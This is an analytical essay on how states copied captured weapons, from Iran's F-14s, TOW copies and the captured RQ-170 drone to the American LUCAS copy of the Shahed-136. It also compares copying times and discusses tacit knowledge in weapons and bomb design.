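Iran had 79 F-14s to study but never built one, though it did copy the TOW anti-tank missile. A TOW gunner keeps a sight on the target. The launcher tracks a light source at the back of the missile, calculates how far the missile has strayed and sends corrections through wires that unwind behind it, so the missile needs no seeker. The Iranian copy, the Toophan, went into mass production around 1988, about nine years after the revolution. Armies fire anti-tank missiles in large numbers, so it was worth setting up a factory to make them.

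Iran's versions of the F-5 took longer. The Saeqeh, which first flew in 2004, is essentially an F-5 with two tail fins instead of one. The Kowsar, which Iran presented in 2018, has newer cockpit electronics. Outside analysts suspect that Iran built at least some of these aircraft from existing F-5s. If so, Iranian industry can overhaul and modify a simple fighter but may not be able to build a complete one.

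The F-14 would have been much harder to copy. About a quarter of its structure was titanium, including the box that held the pivoting wings, and Grumman welded these parts with electron beams. A copy would also have needed the engines, the radar and the custom microchips that adjusted the wings in flight. There is no good evidence that Iran tried, and it may have had better uses for its money. Michigan Public reports that Iran's effort to make key parts for its American weapons also helped its ballistic missile and drone programmes. By the time an American RQ-170 drone came down in Iran in 2011, Iranian engineers had three decades of practice with American equipment.

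Iran needed a replacement for the Phoenix more urgently. The missile needed coolant to work, and the CIA listed coolant among Iran's shortages in 1984. A lack of thermal batteries ended the missile's use in 1986, according to Smithsonian magazine. Iranian engineers adapted the ground-launched Hawk so that an F-14 could carry it. They tested it successfully in 1986 but gave up because of guidance problems.

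The later Fakour-90 puts the Hawk's guidance system into a body based on the Phoenix. The first pre-production missiles arrived in 2017, nearly 40 years after Iran received the original. A Phoenix used its own small radar to find the target near the end of its flight. A Hawk has no radar of its own and follows the echoes from a radar on the ground, so a missile with Hawk guidance would need the fighter to keep its radar on the target. Iran had apparently reproduced the body of the Phoenix but replaced its most advanced part, the guidance system, with an older one.

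### Did the Soviet Union learn from Iran's F-14s?

Some writers have claimed that Iran let Soviet engineers examine an F-14 or a Phoenix. They point to the R-33, the long-range missile of the Soviet MiG-31 interceptor, which looks much like the Phoenix and does a similar job.

The dates make copying very unlikely. The MiG-31 first flew in 1975, before Iran received its first F-14 in January 1976, and entered service with the R-33 missile in 1981. If Soviet engineers first saw a Phoenix after the revolution, they had about two years to copy, test and produce it. They may have needed nearly three for the K-13, a far simpler missile. The designs also differ, since the MiG-31's radar steered its beam electronically while the F-14's had to turn its antenna, and the R-33 lacked the radar that the Phoenix carried for its final approach. Relations between Iran and the Soviet Union were also poor.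 In 1984 the CIA thought Iran was too suspicious of the Soviets even to ask them directly for aircraft.

Soviet specialists may still have seen some of the equipment. Russian factories that made F-14 parts must have had drawings or samples. An Iranian crew also reportedly defected to Iraq with an F-14 in 1986, and Iraq bought many of its weapons from Moscow. Details of the radar would have helped Soviet engineers jam it, but nothing they learned in 1986 could have influenced the design of a missile that had already been in service for five years. The US Navy had to assume that the Phoenix's secrets were lost. It was already working on an improved version, the AIM-54C, and the revolution made that work more urgent.

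### Stingers in Afghanistan

The Stinger is a heat-seeking missile that one person can fire from the shoulder. It weighs about 35 pounds with its launcher, and the first version could hit aircraft 4 km away and up to 11,500 feet high. The CIA supplied it through Pakistan to the mujahideen, the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet occupation. StrategyPage (2001) estimates that they received about 1,000 in 1986 and 1987 and had about 500 left when the Soviets withdrew in 1989. Other estimates of the number supplied exceed 2,000.

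Several states obtained Stingers before the war ended. Soviet special forces captured some near Kandahar in January 1987, a few months after the mujahideen first fired the missile. That October, American forces found Stinger parts on an Iranian boat in the Persian Gulf, and in 1988 Qatar displayed Stingers in a military parade. Some accounts say North Korea also obtained them, but the evidence is thinner. According to Rare Historical Photos, the United States made its last deliveries in 1988, after increasing reports that fighters were selling the missiles to Iran.

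The CIA then tried to buy the missiles back. Rare Historical Photos gives a budget of $55 million for about 300 Stingers, or $183,300 each. But Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, gives a price of $65,000 each in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission. At that price, $55 million would have bought almost 850 missiles, more than StrategyPage estimates were left. Both figures can be right only if the price rose steeply or much of the money was spent on something else.

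The price of a Stinger rose, partly because of the CIA's own offers. An owner who knew the Americans wanted his missile could wait for a better offer or sell to somebody else. A press report reposted by Steven Warran Backstage (2013) describes elders near Peshawar, Pakistan, who would agree to find a Stinger within days if paid cash in advance. By then the CIA and Pakistani intelligence had been searching together for nearly two years.

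The United States resumed buying back Stingers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at $120,000 per missile. Someone involved in the deals told Dawn that the buyers had retrieved 26 and that more than 200 were still missing. A widely quoted estimate of 600 missing in 1996 exceeds StrategyPage's figure for all the Stingers left in 1989, so it seems that nobody kept a reliable count.

### Missiles with dead batteries

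Before firing a Stinger, the user fits a small unit containing a battery and compressed gas into the grip. The unit powers the missile and cools its heat detector for about 45 seconds. Each unit works only once, so every false alarm uses one up. A second battery, inside the missile, powers it in flight. These parts deteriorate in storage, and an Afghan commander had no factory to order replacements from.

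StrategyPage suggested in 2001 that several hundred Stingers might still be in Afghanistan, with dead batteries. The defence analyst Rahul Bedi told RFE/RL that many of the missiles must have degraded, and doubted that even the CIA knew how many still worked. These are sensible inferences from the missiles' age but not test results, and a single working Stinger could bring down an airliner.

A better-equipped holder could make old Stingers work again. The US Army refurbished nearly 1,900 that it had considered unserviceable, saving about $50,000 on each, or about $95 million in total, according to Militarnyi's *Stinger Missile Upgrade*. Iran, which had its own missile factories, might have done something similar on a small scale. Expiry therefore most limits captors with little absorptive capacity, who are also the least likely to build a copy.

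Expiry also does little to protect the design. An engineer can take apart an expired Stinger and study its seeker, or power the seeker from a laboratory supply. The Afghan intelligence service later offered to buy leftover Stingers whether they worked or not, according to The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*. The service was worried about terrorists, but an owner that wanted to keep the design from a rival would also have reason to buy missiles that no longer work.

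An owner could design a weapon to depend on something that must be renewed, such as a part or a code, although the Stinger's makers did not choose its batteries as a security measure. For an onboard model, this dependency would have to be designed in, because a file of weights needs no spares. Iran's experience suggests choosing something that the captor can neither buy elsewhere nor improvise. Iran found tyres easily, but it had to stop using one of the best missiles in the world for lack of batteries. The owner's own troops would need the renewals too, and a unit cut off from its supplies for long enough could find that its weapons had expired during a battle.

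## The RQ-170 drone taken by Iran, and an American copy of an Iranian drone

On 4 December 2011 Iranian officials announced that they had captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel near Kashmar, about 225 km from the Afghan border. The RQ-170, a jet-powered spy drone that the CIA flew over Iran's nuclear sites, was far more secret than the F-14s Iran had bought. It is a flying wing, with no tail and no separate fuselage, and its shape and coatings make it hard to detect by radar. According to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*, the CIA had also used RQ-170s to watch the house in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden was hiding.

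### How the drone came down

Within two weeks, an Iranian engineer working on the captured drone gave an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists first jammed the radio link to the drone's operators, which left it flying on autopilot. They then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He said the two sites were at almost the same altitude, but a difference of a few metres damaged the drone's underside, which was why Iranian television showed it with anti-American banners covering the undercarriage.

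A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a false signal that arrives a millionth of a second late makes a satellite seem 300 metres further away. The real signals are weak, and a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. In 2003 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, described how an attacker could first send a target signals that give its true position, then gradually change them to give a false one.

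American officials blamed a malfunction. According to the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, one official put the chance of a malfunction at 95 percent and another called the Iranian story "ludicrous". Goldsmith also doubted the Iranian story.

The best evidence for the Iranian account is that a Revolutionary Guards general, Moharam Gholizadeh, claimed in September 2011, before Iran took the drone, that it could divert GPS-guided missiles in this way, so Iran did not invent the technique later to explain a lucky find. The drone was also nearly intact, which American officials could not explain at the time.

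But GPS specialists cited in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) considered the method technically possible but were not confident it had been used. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake than civilian ones. An aircraft of this kind normally also tracks its own movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose readings should have conflicted with a GPS position hundreds of kilometres off. Experts quoted by the Iran Times doubted that Iranian radar could have found the drone in the first place.

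A malfunction, or jamming followed by an uncontrolled descent, seems more likely than a precisely guided landing. A malfunction easily explains the lost contact. The soft landing is harder to explain, but a light aircraft with a large wing may come down gently without control, and the damaged belly fits a crash landing as well as it fits a guided landing with an error in altitude. The engineer is the only detailed source for the hijacking claim, and he worked for the government that benefited from it.

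The Revolutionary Guards knew the drone might be rigged to destroy itself, but according to the engineer they were too excited to stay away. President Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

### From a mock-up to a working drone

| Date | Event | Time since capture |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Iran releases video that it says came from the drone | 14 months |
| 11 May 2014 | Iran displays a copy beside the original | 29 months |
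| 10 November 2014 | Iran announces the copy's first flight | 35 months |
| 1 October 2016 | Iran shows an armed version, the Saegheh | 58 months |
| 10 February 2018 | Israel shoots down a flying-wing drone launched from Syria | 6 years 2 months |
| 15 March 2021 | Israeli F-35s intercept two more | 9 years 3 months |
| 2 April 2026 | The US military releases video of a strike on a similar drone | 14 years 4 months |

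The 2013 video shows the area around Kandahar airfield, the drone's base in Afghanistan. If the video is genuine, Iran had read at least part of the drone's memory within 14 months of capturing it. The Aviationist accepts that the footage came from the RQ-170, but NDTV notes that nobody has conclusively established this.

Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, attended the display in May 2014. Industry sources dismissed the Iranian aircraft as cheap mock-ups in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake*. One of them, quoted by Fox News, found it suspicious that the landing gear and tyres were identical to the original's. He argued that a factory building a working copy would have used whatever spare parts it had, such as those for Iran's F-5 fighters. The argument is good but not conclusive, because Tupolev's engineers copied useless details of the B-29, although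 they also used Soviet engines and guns where they could.

The film of the November flight did not convince people who knew the aircraft. In The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?*, an aerospace engineer said that the drone rocked from side to side too quickly for a large aircraft. Small aircraft rock faster than large ones of the same shape, by roughly the square root of the ratio of their sizes. The engineer guessed that the drone was a one-fifth scale model, which would rock about 2.2 times as fast as a full-size RQ-170 and have a wingspan of about 13 feet instead of 66. A civil helicopter also kept pace with the drone at only 80 to 90 knots.

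*Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone* (Carey, 2014) reports that Iran promised to have at least four copies in service by March 2015. The fleet Iran showed in 2016 consisted of smaller drones.

The sceptics were probably right about what they saw in 2014, but Iran later built flying wings that worked. In February 2018 one took off near Palmyra in Syria, crossed northern Jordan and entered Israel, where an Apache helicopter shot it down. Brigadier General Tomer Bar of the Israeli Air Force told reporters that Iran had "more or less duplicated" the RQ-170, and identified the drone as a Shahed-171, Iran's name for the full-size copy (Defense News, 2018).

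That identification is doubtful. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, pointed out that the Israeli video showed no trail of hot jet exhaust. Experts quoted in The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy* thought the drone's shape strongly resembled the Saegheh, which is smaller. The Israeli military gave the drone's wingspan as about 85 feet, which is very unlikely because the copy would then be much larger than the original. Iran called the Israeli claim "ridiculous", but Israel had the wreckage.

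Inbar also took the shoot-down as a sign that Iran needed to improve its stealth. The shoot-down is weak evidence of that because, according to Bar, Israel had followed the drone from take-off, and radar operators who know where to look can find an aircraft they would otherwise miss.

According to Janes (2022), the Israeli military called the two drones of 2021 a new type, the Shahed-197, while Iranian sources identified them as a Shahed-191 and a Shahed-181. Whichever identification is correct, the drones were Iranian and flew a long way towards a defended border, which a mock-up could not have done.

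It is less clear what American forces hit in 2026. One analyst thought it was possibly a Shahed-171 or a Shahed-191. The Aviationist suspects the targets in the video were decoys, because a missile launcher hit in the same video did not set off the further explosions expected from fuel and warheads. The video therefore does not prove Iran had a working full-size copy.

### The same shape at a smaller size

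Iran Watch, which tracks Iranian weapons programmes, lists five drones in the family. All the performance figures come from Iranian sources, and an Iranian defence analyst supplied the sizes.

| Drone | Size compared with the RQ-170 | Engine | Claimed range | Claimed top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-171 | 100% | turbofan | 2,200 km | 460 km/h |
| Shahed-191 | 60% | turbojet | 500 km | 350 km/h |
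| Shahed-181 | 60% | piston | 1,150 km | 220 km/h |
| Shahed-161 | 40% | turbojet | 150 km | 275 km/h |
| Shahed-141 | 40% | piston | 1,300 km | 220 km/h |

Shrinking an aircraft reduces its internal volume much faster than its length. A copy at 60 percent of the original's length and width has 36 percent of its wing area and only about 22 percent of its internal volume. At 40 percent, the volume falls to about 6 percent. The fuel, cameras, radios and bombs have to fit into that space. This helps explain why the small jets have short ranges, and why Iran also built versions with piston engines, which are slower but burn less fuel.

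Iran reproduced the RQ-170's outline and general layout, and it learned to keep its copies stable in flight. This is difficult because a flying wing has no tail to steady it, so its autopilot must correct it constantly. TWZ's *Iran Unveils Fleet of Combat Drones, Claims They’re Copies of Captured RQ-170* ridicules the 2016 drones overall but says stable flight would be "somewhat impressive".

The drones that Iran showed in 2016 lacked most of the rest of the RQ-170. They had no landing gear or visible sensors, and one had an air intake like the original's with nothing behind it. Their propellers would have reflected radar, as would the missiles under one of them.

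Iran's engineers had the chance to study the coatings. By 2016 the captured RQ-170 had lost much of its radar-absorbing material and the tape that sealed its seams. But the Iran Times (2014) reported that the Revolutionary Guards did not mention the coating when they presented their copy in 2014. As with the F-117 wreckage, a sample alone would not have shown them how to make the coating.

The satellite link was probably the hardest part to copy, because most of it was never on the drone. It also needs satellites, ground stations and control software. TWZ thought that the Iranian drones relied on a direct radio link instead, which the curve of the Earth limits. The maximum distance to a ground antenna is roughly

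distance in km = 4.1 × √(altitude in metres)

At the Shahed-191's claimed ceiling of 9,200 metres, this comes to about 390 km, less than its claimed range of 500 km. Beyond 390 km, the drone would have to follow a programmed route or use another aircraft as a relay.

Later versions were better. The Aviationist reported in 2020 that some had internal bays for small bombs. A film from November 2023 shows workers taking drone bodies out of what appear to be fibreglass moulds, and a car launching a jet-powered version. Iran labelled the drone in the film a Shahed-171, but it was relatively small, and a car could hardly launch an aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan. IntelliNews' *Iran tests Shahed 161 drone engine at aerospace exhibition* is further evidence that at least some of the jets are not just mock-ups.

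Iran could also benefit from the RQ-170 without building anything. In USIP's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*, one specialist suggested that Iran could use it to adjust its radars to detect stealth drones. Iran could also examine the sensors to learn what the Americans were looking for, and then hide its facilities better. These gains might well be worth more than the copies, but outsiders can hardly measure them.

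### The American copy

NDTV traces Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, and the later American copy of it, to Iran's capture of the RQ-170. The connection between the RQ-170 and the Shahed-136 is doubtful. The Shahed-136 is a slow, propeller-driven drone that flies to a fixed target and explodes, and defence analysts believe it is a copy of the Harpy, an Israeli drone, according to Stone, Jeans and Roulette of Reuters. If they are right, the American drone also derives from the Israeli design.

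The Shahed-136 is about 3.5 metres long and weighs 200 kg, with a triangular wing and a small two-stroke engine. Russia has launched thousands of them at Ukraine. The United States obtained one from Ukraine in early 2024, according to Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official at the time, who was interviewed for *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* (Altman, 2026). SOFX, a military news site, describes a damaged drone captured "a few years ago", which may be the same one.

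An American official quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Deploys Shahed-136 Clones To Middle East As A Warning To Iran* said of the Iranian drone, "We took a look and reverse-engineered it." SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, built the copy, which the Pentagon calls the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). According to Sandboxx, it began as a target so that American troops could practise shooting down something that flew like a Shahed. Officials then realized that the target would make a cheap weapon, and about a year of further development and testing followed.

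The proposal for a weapon reached Horowitz in May 2024. He recalled that it needed only tens of millions of dollars, but that nobody had budgeted for it. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, the Pentagon chose LUCAS that year over more mature designs while it was still a mock-up, and the choice was controversial. The Pentagon showed the drone publicly in July 2025 and announced on 3 December that a squadron was already in the Middle East. On 16 December a crew launched one from the warship USS Santa Barbara. American forces first used LUCAS in combat in the opening strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

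Copying the drone therefore took a little under two years from the first specimen to a deployed squadron, and about two years to combat. Some published figures are much shorter. The Indiana National Guard's *Indiana Guard innovation accelerates timeline for Combat Attack System* (2026) gives seven months, but counts from the first public demonstration, when the drone already existed. Even the two-year figure excludes the period before the United States had a Shahed to examine. Russia had been firing them at Ukraine since 2022, and Horowitz said that the United States was then spending "zero dollars" on weapons of this kind.

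A LUCAS costs about $35,000, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* gives $55,000 or less. Horowitz estimated that 46,000 LUCAS drones could be bought for the price of 400 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which implies about $4 million per Tomahawk if each drone costs $35,000. A retired officer quoted by Aerospace America put the missile at over $2 million. At $2 million each, 400 missiles would cost as much as about 23,000 drones. Comparing prices alone overstates the drone's advantage, because it has a much smaller warhead and is, in Horowitz's words, "pretty easy to shoot down".

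LUCAS has a range of 500 miles, according to DefenseScoop, while the US Army puts the Shahed-136's range at about 1,240 miles. The closely related American target drone carries 40 pounds, less than half the weight of the Shahed's 88-pound warhead. But some LUCAS drones have a camera and a satellite link, so an operator can redirect them in flight, whereas the basic Shahed flies to coordinates set before launch.

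Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that the Americans had "pulled the guts out" of the captured Iranian drone. Iran had also kept the shape of the American drone and changed what was inside, but its substitutes were mostly worse than the originals. The Americans could fit electronics at least as good as Iran's.

### Why LUCAS took less time

Almost nothing in the Shahed-136 would be difficult for an American factory to make. It flies at about 100 knots, so its skin doesn't get hot. It flies one way, so it needs no landing gear and its engine only has to last for one flight. It relies on large numbers to get past air defences, so it needs no stealth coating. Horowitz said that companies can build LUCAS with modified commercial manufacturing. Because the design is so simple, the step from a mock-up to a working drone was short, whereas an RQ-170 mock-up lacks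 nearly everything that makes the original valuable.

The Americans also had more industry to draw on. According to Stone and colleagues, they paired LUCAS with existing satellite systems from Viasat and SpaceX during development, and the startup Noda supplied software for controlling several drones at once. Iran was under sanctions and had no comparable satellite network.

The two cases differ in both the weapon and the captor, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. But Russia makes its own versions of the Shahed-136, Chinese companies have shown several lookalikes, and Russia is reportedly helping North Korea to produce it. Some of these countries had Iranian or Russian help, but none needed American industry, so the simplicity of the design was probably the larger factor.

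Cheap attack drones are useful mainly in large numbers, and the Americans were slower to build up those numbers. In March 2026, weeks after the first combat use, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the stock of LUCAS drones was "in the dozens". Because the government owns the design, it can give the plans to several companies at once. It planned to select five manufacturers. In November a California robotics company, Machina, received $9 million to prove that its robots can build the drones at remote locations, according to Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*.

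## How fast copying happened and what limited it

In this table, copying times run from the captor's first physical access to the weapon. A dash means that there is no known copy.

| Item | Condition when taken | Captor | Use | Time to first flight or test | Time to service | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | Three flyable, one wrecked | Soviet Union | Copied as the Tu-4 | 34 months | 4½ to 5½ years | Materials and instruments new to Soviet suppliers |
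| Sidewinder missile | One dud, seeker incomplete | Soviet Union | Copied as the K-13 | Probably under 2 years | 1 to almost 3 years | The missing parts |
| The same Sidewinder | One dud | China | Copied as the PL-2, with Soviet help | 9 years | At least 9 years | Very young missile industry |
| MiG-25 | Intact, held for 67 days | Japan, with the United States | Studied | – | – | No wish to copy |
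| MiG-17s and MiG-21s | Airworthy | United States | Flown in tests and training | – | – | No wish to copy |
| F-117 | Wreckage | Yugoslavia, then Russia and probably China | Studied at most | – | – | Fragments only |
| Pueblo's cipher machines | Partly smashed, with manuals and spares | North Korea, probably also the Soviet Union | Studied | – | – | Secret keys |
| EP-3's equipment | Partly smashed, much software intact | China | Studied | – | – | Erased keys |
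| F-14 | 79 in working order | Iran | Flown in combat | – | – | Titanium structure, electronics, spares |
| Phoenix missile | 284 in working order | Iran | Fired, later partly copied as the Fakour-90 | Unknown | Almost 40 years, to pre-production missiles | Guidance |
| TOW missile | Working | Iran | Copied as the Toophan | Unknown | About 9 years from the revolution, to mass production | Unclear |
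| Stinger missile | Working | Afghan fighters, later Iran and others | Fired, sold, studied | – | – | Batteries, and no industry in Afghanistan |
| RQ-170 drone | Nearly intact | Iran | Copied in outline, mostly at a smaller size | 35 months, by Iran's account | About 6 years to a proven mission | Coating, satellite link |
| Shahed-136 drone | One, possibly damaged | United States | Copied as LUCAS | Under 2 years | Just under 2 years | Late start, slow production |

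Seven of the 14 entries led to a copy of some kind.

### Five possible explanations

Simple weapons were usually quicker to copy. The two fastest copies were of a small missile and a slow propeller drone, while Iran never reproduced the F-14 and copied little more than the shape of the RQ-170. But complexity doesn't explain why China took nine years to copy a missile that the Soviet Union copied and put into service within three, or why Iran took about nine years to copy the TOW, even though it has no seeker.

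Copying time also grew much more slowly than the number of parts. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts and the Sidewinder about 24 moving ones, yet the bomber took at most five or six times as long to reach service. Tupolev could spread the work over more than 900 organizations. A captor can copy a large machine faster by adding factories, if it can coordinate them. More factories help much less with a single very difficult component, such as the Spey engine, which took China nearly three decades.

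The captor's industry explains more of the differences in the table than the weapon's complexity does. The Soviet Union and China worked from the same Sidewinder, but the Soviet Union, which already made air-to-air missiles, finished years earlier. Iran could make a TOW but not the Phoenix's guidance system. Although the United States had the strongest industry, it copied only the Shahed because it rarely wanted what it had captured.

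Extra specimens were of limited help. Iran had 79 F-14s and built no copies, while Soviet engineers copied the Sidewinder from a single incomplete missile. A specimen's condition matters most when the captor has only fragments, as with the F-117. Condition also matters more for exploitation than for copying. For example, the Americans could measure the frequency of the MiG-25's radar because the radar still worked.

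Political priority mainly affected when the copying began. The Soviet Union had B-29s for almost a year before Stalin ordered a copy, and the Americans obtained a Shahed long after Russia had begun firing them at Ukraine. But priority could not make up for missing skills, and Iran did not get the new Phoenix missiles it badly needed during its war with Iraq.

The age of a design explains almost nothing about how fast it was copied. The B-29 and the Sidewinder were both new, and Soviet industry copied them fairly quickly. The Spey engine took China longer to copy, though it was already old when China bought the licence. Age matters more to the value of the finished copy. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, was still new when jets made it obsolete.

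The best predictor of copying speed may be whether the captor already made something similar to the hardest part of the weapon. Soviet factories had built Wright engines and an air-to-air missile, and American companies had everything they needed to build a Shahed. Iran had no experience with radar seekers or stealth coatings. The exception is the B-29's remote-controlled gun system, which Soviet engineers reproduced without having made anything like it.

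### Has copying become harder?

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the most advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years. They dispute the old idea of the "advantage of backwardness", which holds that a country that is behind can cheaply copy what the leader paid to invent and avoid the leader's mistakes. They think this works only if the follower can build the necessary industry fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date. In their view, the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet.

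By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of components:

pairs = components × (components − 1) ÷ 2

A machine with 300 components has about 45,000 pairs of components, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. The components in most pairs never affect each other, so these counts overstate the difficulty, but engineers still have to find the pairs that do interact.

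These component counts are rough. The B-29's 105,000 parts in 1944 already exceed the figure for the 1950s, so the totals must depend on what counts as a component. The growth of software is harder to dispute. The F-4 of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million.

Civilian industry has also become less useful for copying weapons. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make aircraft engines. Military jet engines now require machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. John Walker's spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the Americans made their quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

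Even a weapon's original maker can lose the ability to produce it. The United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. According to Gilli and Gilli, success took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. Much of that would presumably have gone on tooling and suppliers, so the figure only partly reflects lost know-how.

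The paper tests its theory on a German success and a Chinese struggle. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship with so many big guns that it made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience building warships and the head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, had held back research on turbines because he feared the cost of better ships. Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as 8-inch British plate, and at the Battle of Jutland in 1916 the two fleets hit with almost the same share of their shells, 2.3 percent for the Germans and 2.45 percent for the British.

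China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and had far more foreign technology, both bought and stolen. The J-20 still took about 20 years to enter service, as long as the F-22. Early prototypes used Russian engines, and the first J-20s in service used an older Chinese engine, because the engine intended for the aircraft was not ready. One of the intended engines had exploded in a ground test in 2015. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015.

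Chinese copies of Russian fighters had similar trouble, even though the engineers had complete aircraft to work from. The engines of the J-11, based on the Su-27, at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. The J-15, reverse-engineered from a Su-33 that China had bought from Ukraine, had to take off from carriers with only half its fuel or only four missiles.

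The Chinese half of this comparison is more convincing than the German half. Germany copied the idea of the Dreadnought without having one to take apart, and Krupp already made some of the world's best armour and guns. China's factories started with experience only of Soviet fighters from the 1950s and 1960s, so some of the gap between five years and 20 must come from differences between the two countries. The Soviet and Chinese copies of the same missile, the Sidewinder, were also years apart.

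Gilli and Gilli also set a demanding standard when they compare the J-20's 20 years of development with the F-22's. By that standard the Tu-4 hardly saved any time either, yet it gave the Soviet Union a modern bomber sooner than its own designers could have. Nobody knows how long China would have taken without foreign technology, so nobody can tell how much time it saved. Gilli and Gilli also put the price of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 at $143 million and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

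### The objections, and China's newer aircraft

The article disputed the views of scholars including Michael Horowitz, who later received the LUCAS proposal at the Pentagon. Horowitz had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal with the people who wrote the article.

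Mauro Gilli told Gady of The Diplomat in 2019 that some production methods take long practice however much a government wants them, and gave Chinese jet engines as his example. He was answering what he said was the most common objection, that a state with enough political will can find a way. Iran's long search for a new Phoenix missile supports his answer. He also said that stolen designs fall short because they may be out of date and may not describe how to make the materials or fit the parts together.

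Robert Farley, another critic, pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of every other country, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). This is a good objection because Russia should have stayed ahead of China if experience matters as much as the theory implies, though a shortage of money may explain part of Russia's delay.

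The theory also applies poorly to drones that designers have deliberately kept simple, because it is about the most advanced weapons. Mauro Gilli said in the same interview that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", and that most countries lacked the communications networks that military drones need. The spread of the Shahed has since revived the debate. His point about networks was sound for a drone like the RQ-170, but a basic Shahed needs no satellite link.

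China's newest aircraft have narrowed the gap the article described. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* describes the Beijing debut of the J-35, China's second stealth fighter, in land-based and carrier-based versions. Two tailless fighters, usually called the J-36 and J-50, have been in flight tests since December 2024. Air Data News reports that the Pentagon expects such aircraft to be in service by 2035. Chinese engineers cannot have copied the two designs from an American fighter in service, because none is tailless.

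China's J-35 looks much like the American F-35. According to EurAsian Times' *"Clear Copy" Of F-35!*, the head of the US Air Force called the land-based version a "clear copy" of the F-35, but several aviation experts replied that a resemblance does not prove copying. The KJ-600 radar aircraft is a more obvious imitation. The Strategist calls it a faithful reproduction of the American E-2, a 60-year-old design.

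Engines have improved more slowly. Janes reports that the Pentagon expects a more powerful Chinese engine, the WS-15, may let upgraded J-20s cruise at supersonic speed, which the F-22 could do in 2005. In 2024 the Pentagon judged that China's air force was improving quickly but had not yet matched the American one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Says Chinese Air Force Nipping at USAF's Heels*. Tactics may be another weakness. Major Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force researcher quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), says that Chinese assessments of American stealth often differ from how the Americans actually use it.

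These aircraft mostly fit the theory's claim that a country catches up by becoming a first-rate manufacturer itself. They fit less well with its prediction that the American lead would last.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The history of nuclear weapons offers separate evidence about tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used that history and designers' recollections to conclude that if one generation of designers retired without training another, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. A file of an AI model's weights would be explicit knowledge by that definition.

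In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by two sociologists, recounts that Britain also took longer than the original project, although it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

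The Soviet delay is ambiguous evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because producing plutonium in a country ruined by war was an enormous task in itself. The British case is ambiguous for a similar reason. An American case isolates the effect better. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes how the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device. They were also trying new designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only cause.

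Pakistan reportedly received blueprints for a Chinese bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. If the reports are right, this removed the hardest industrial problem, but Dennis thinks it did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. The evidence comes from news reports about a secret programme, so it is weak on its own.

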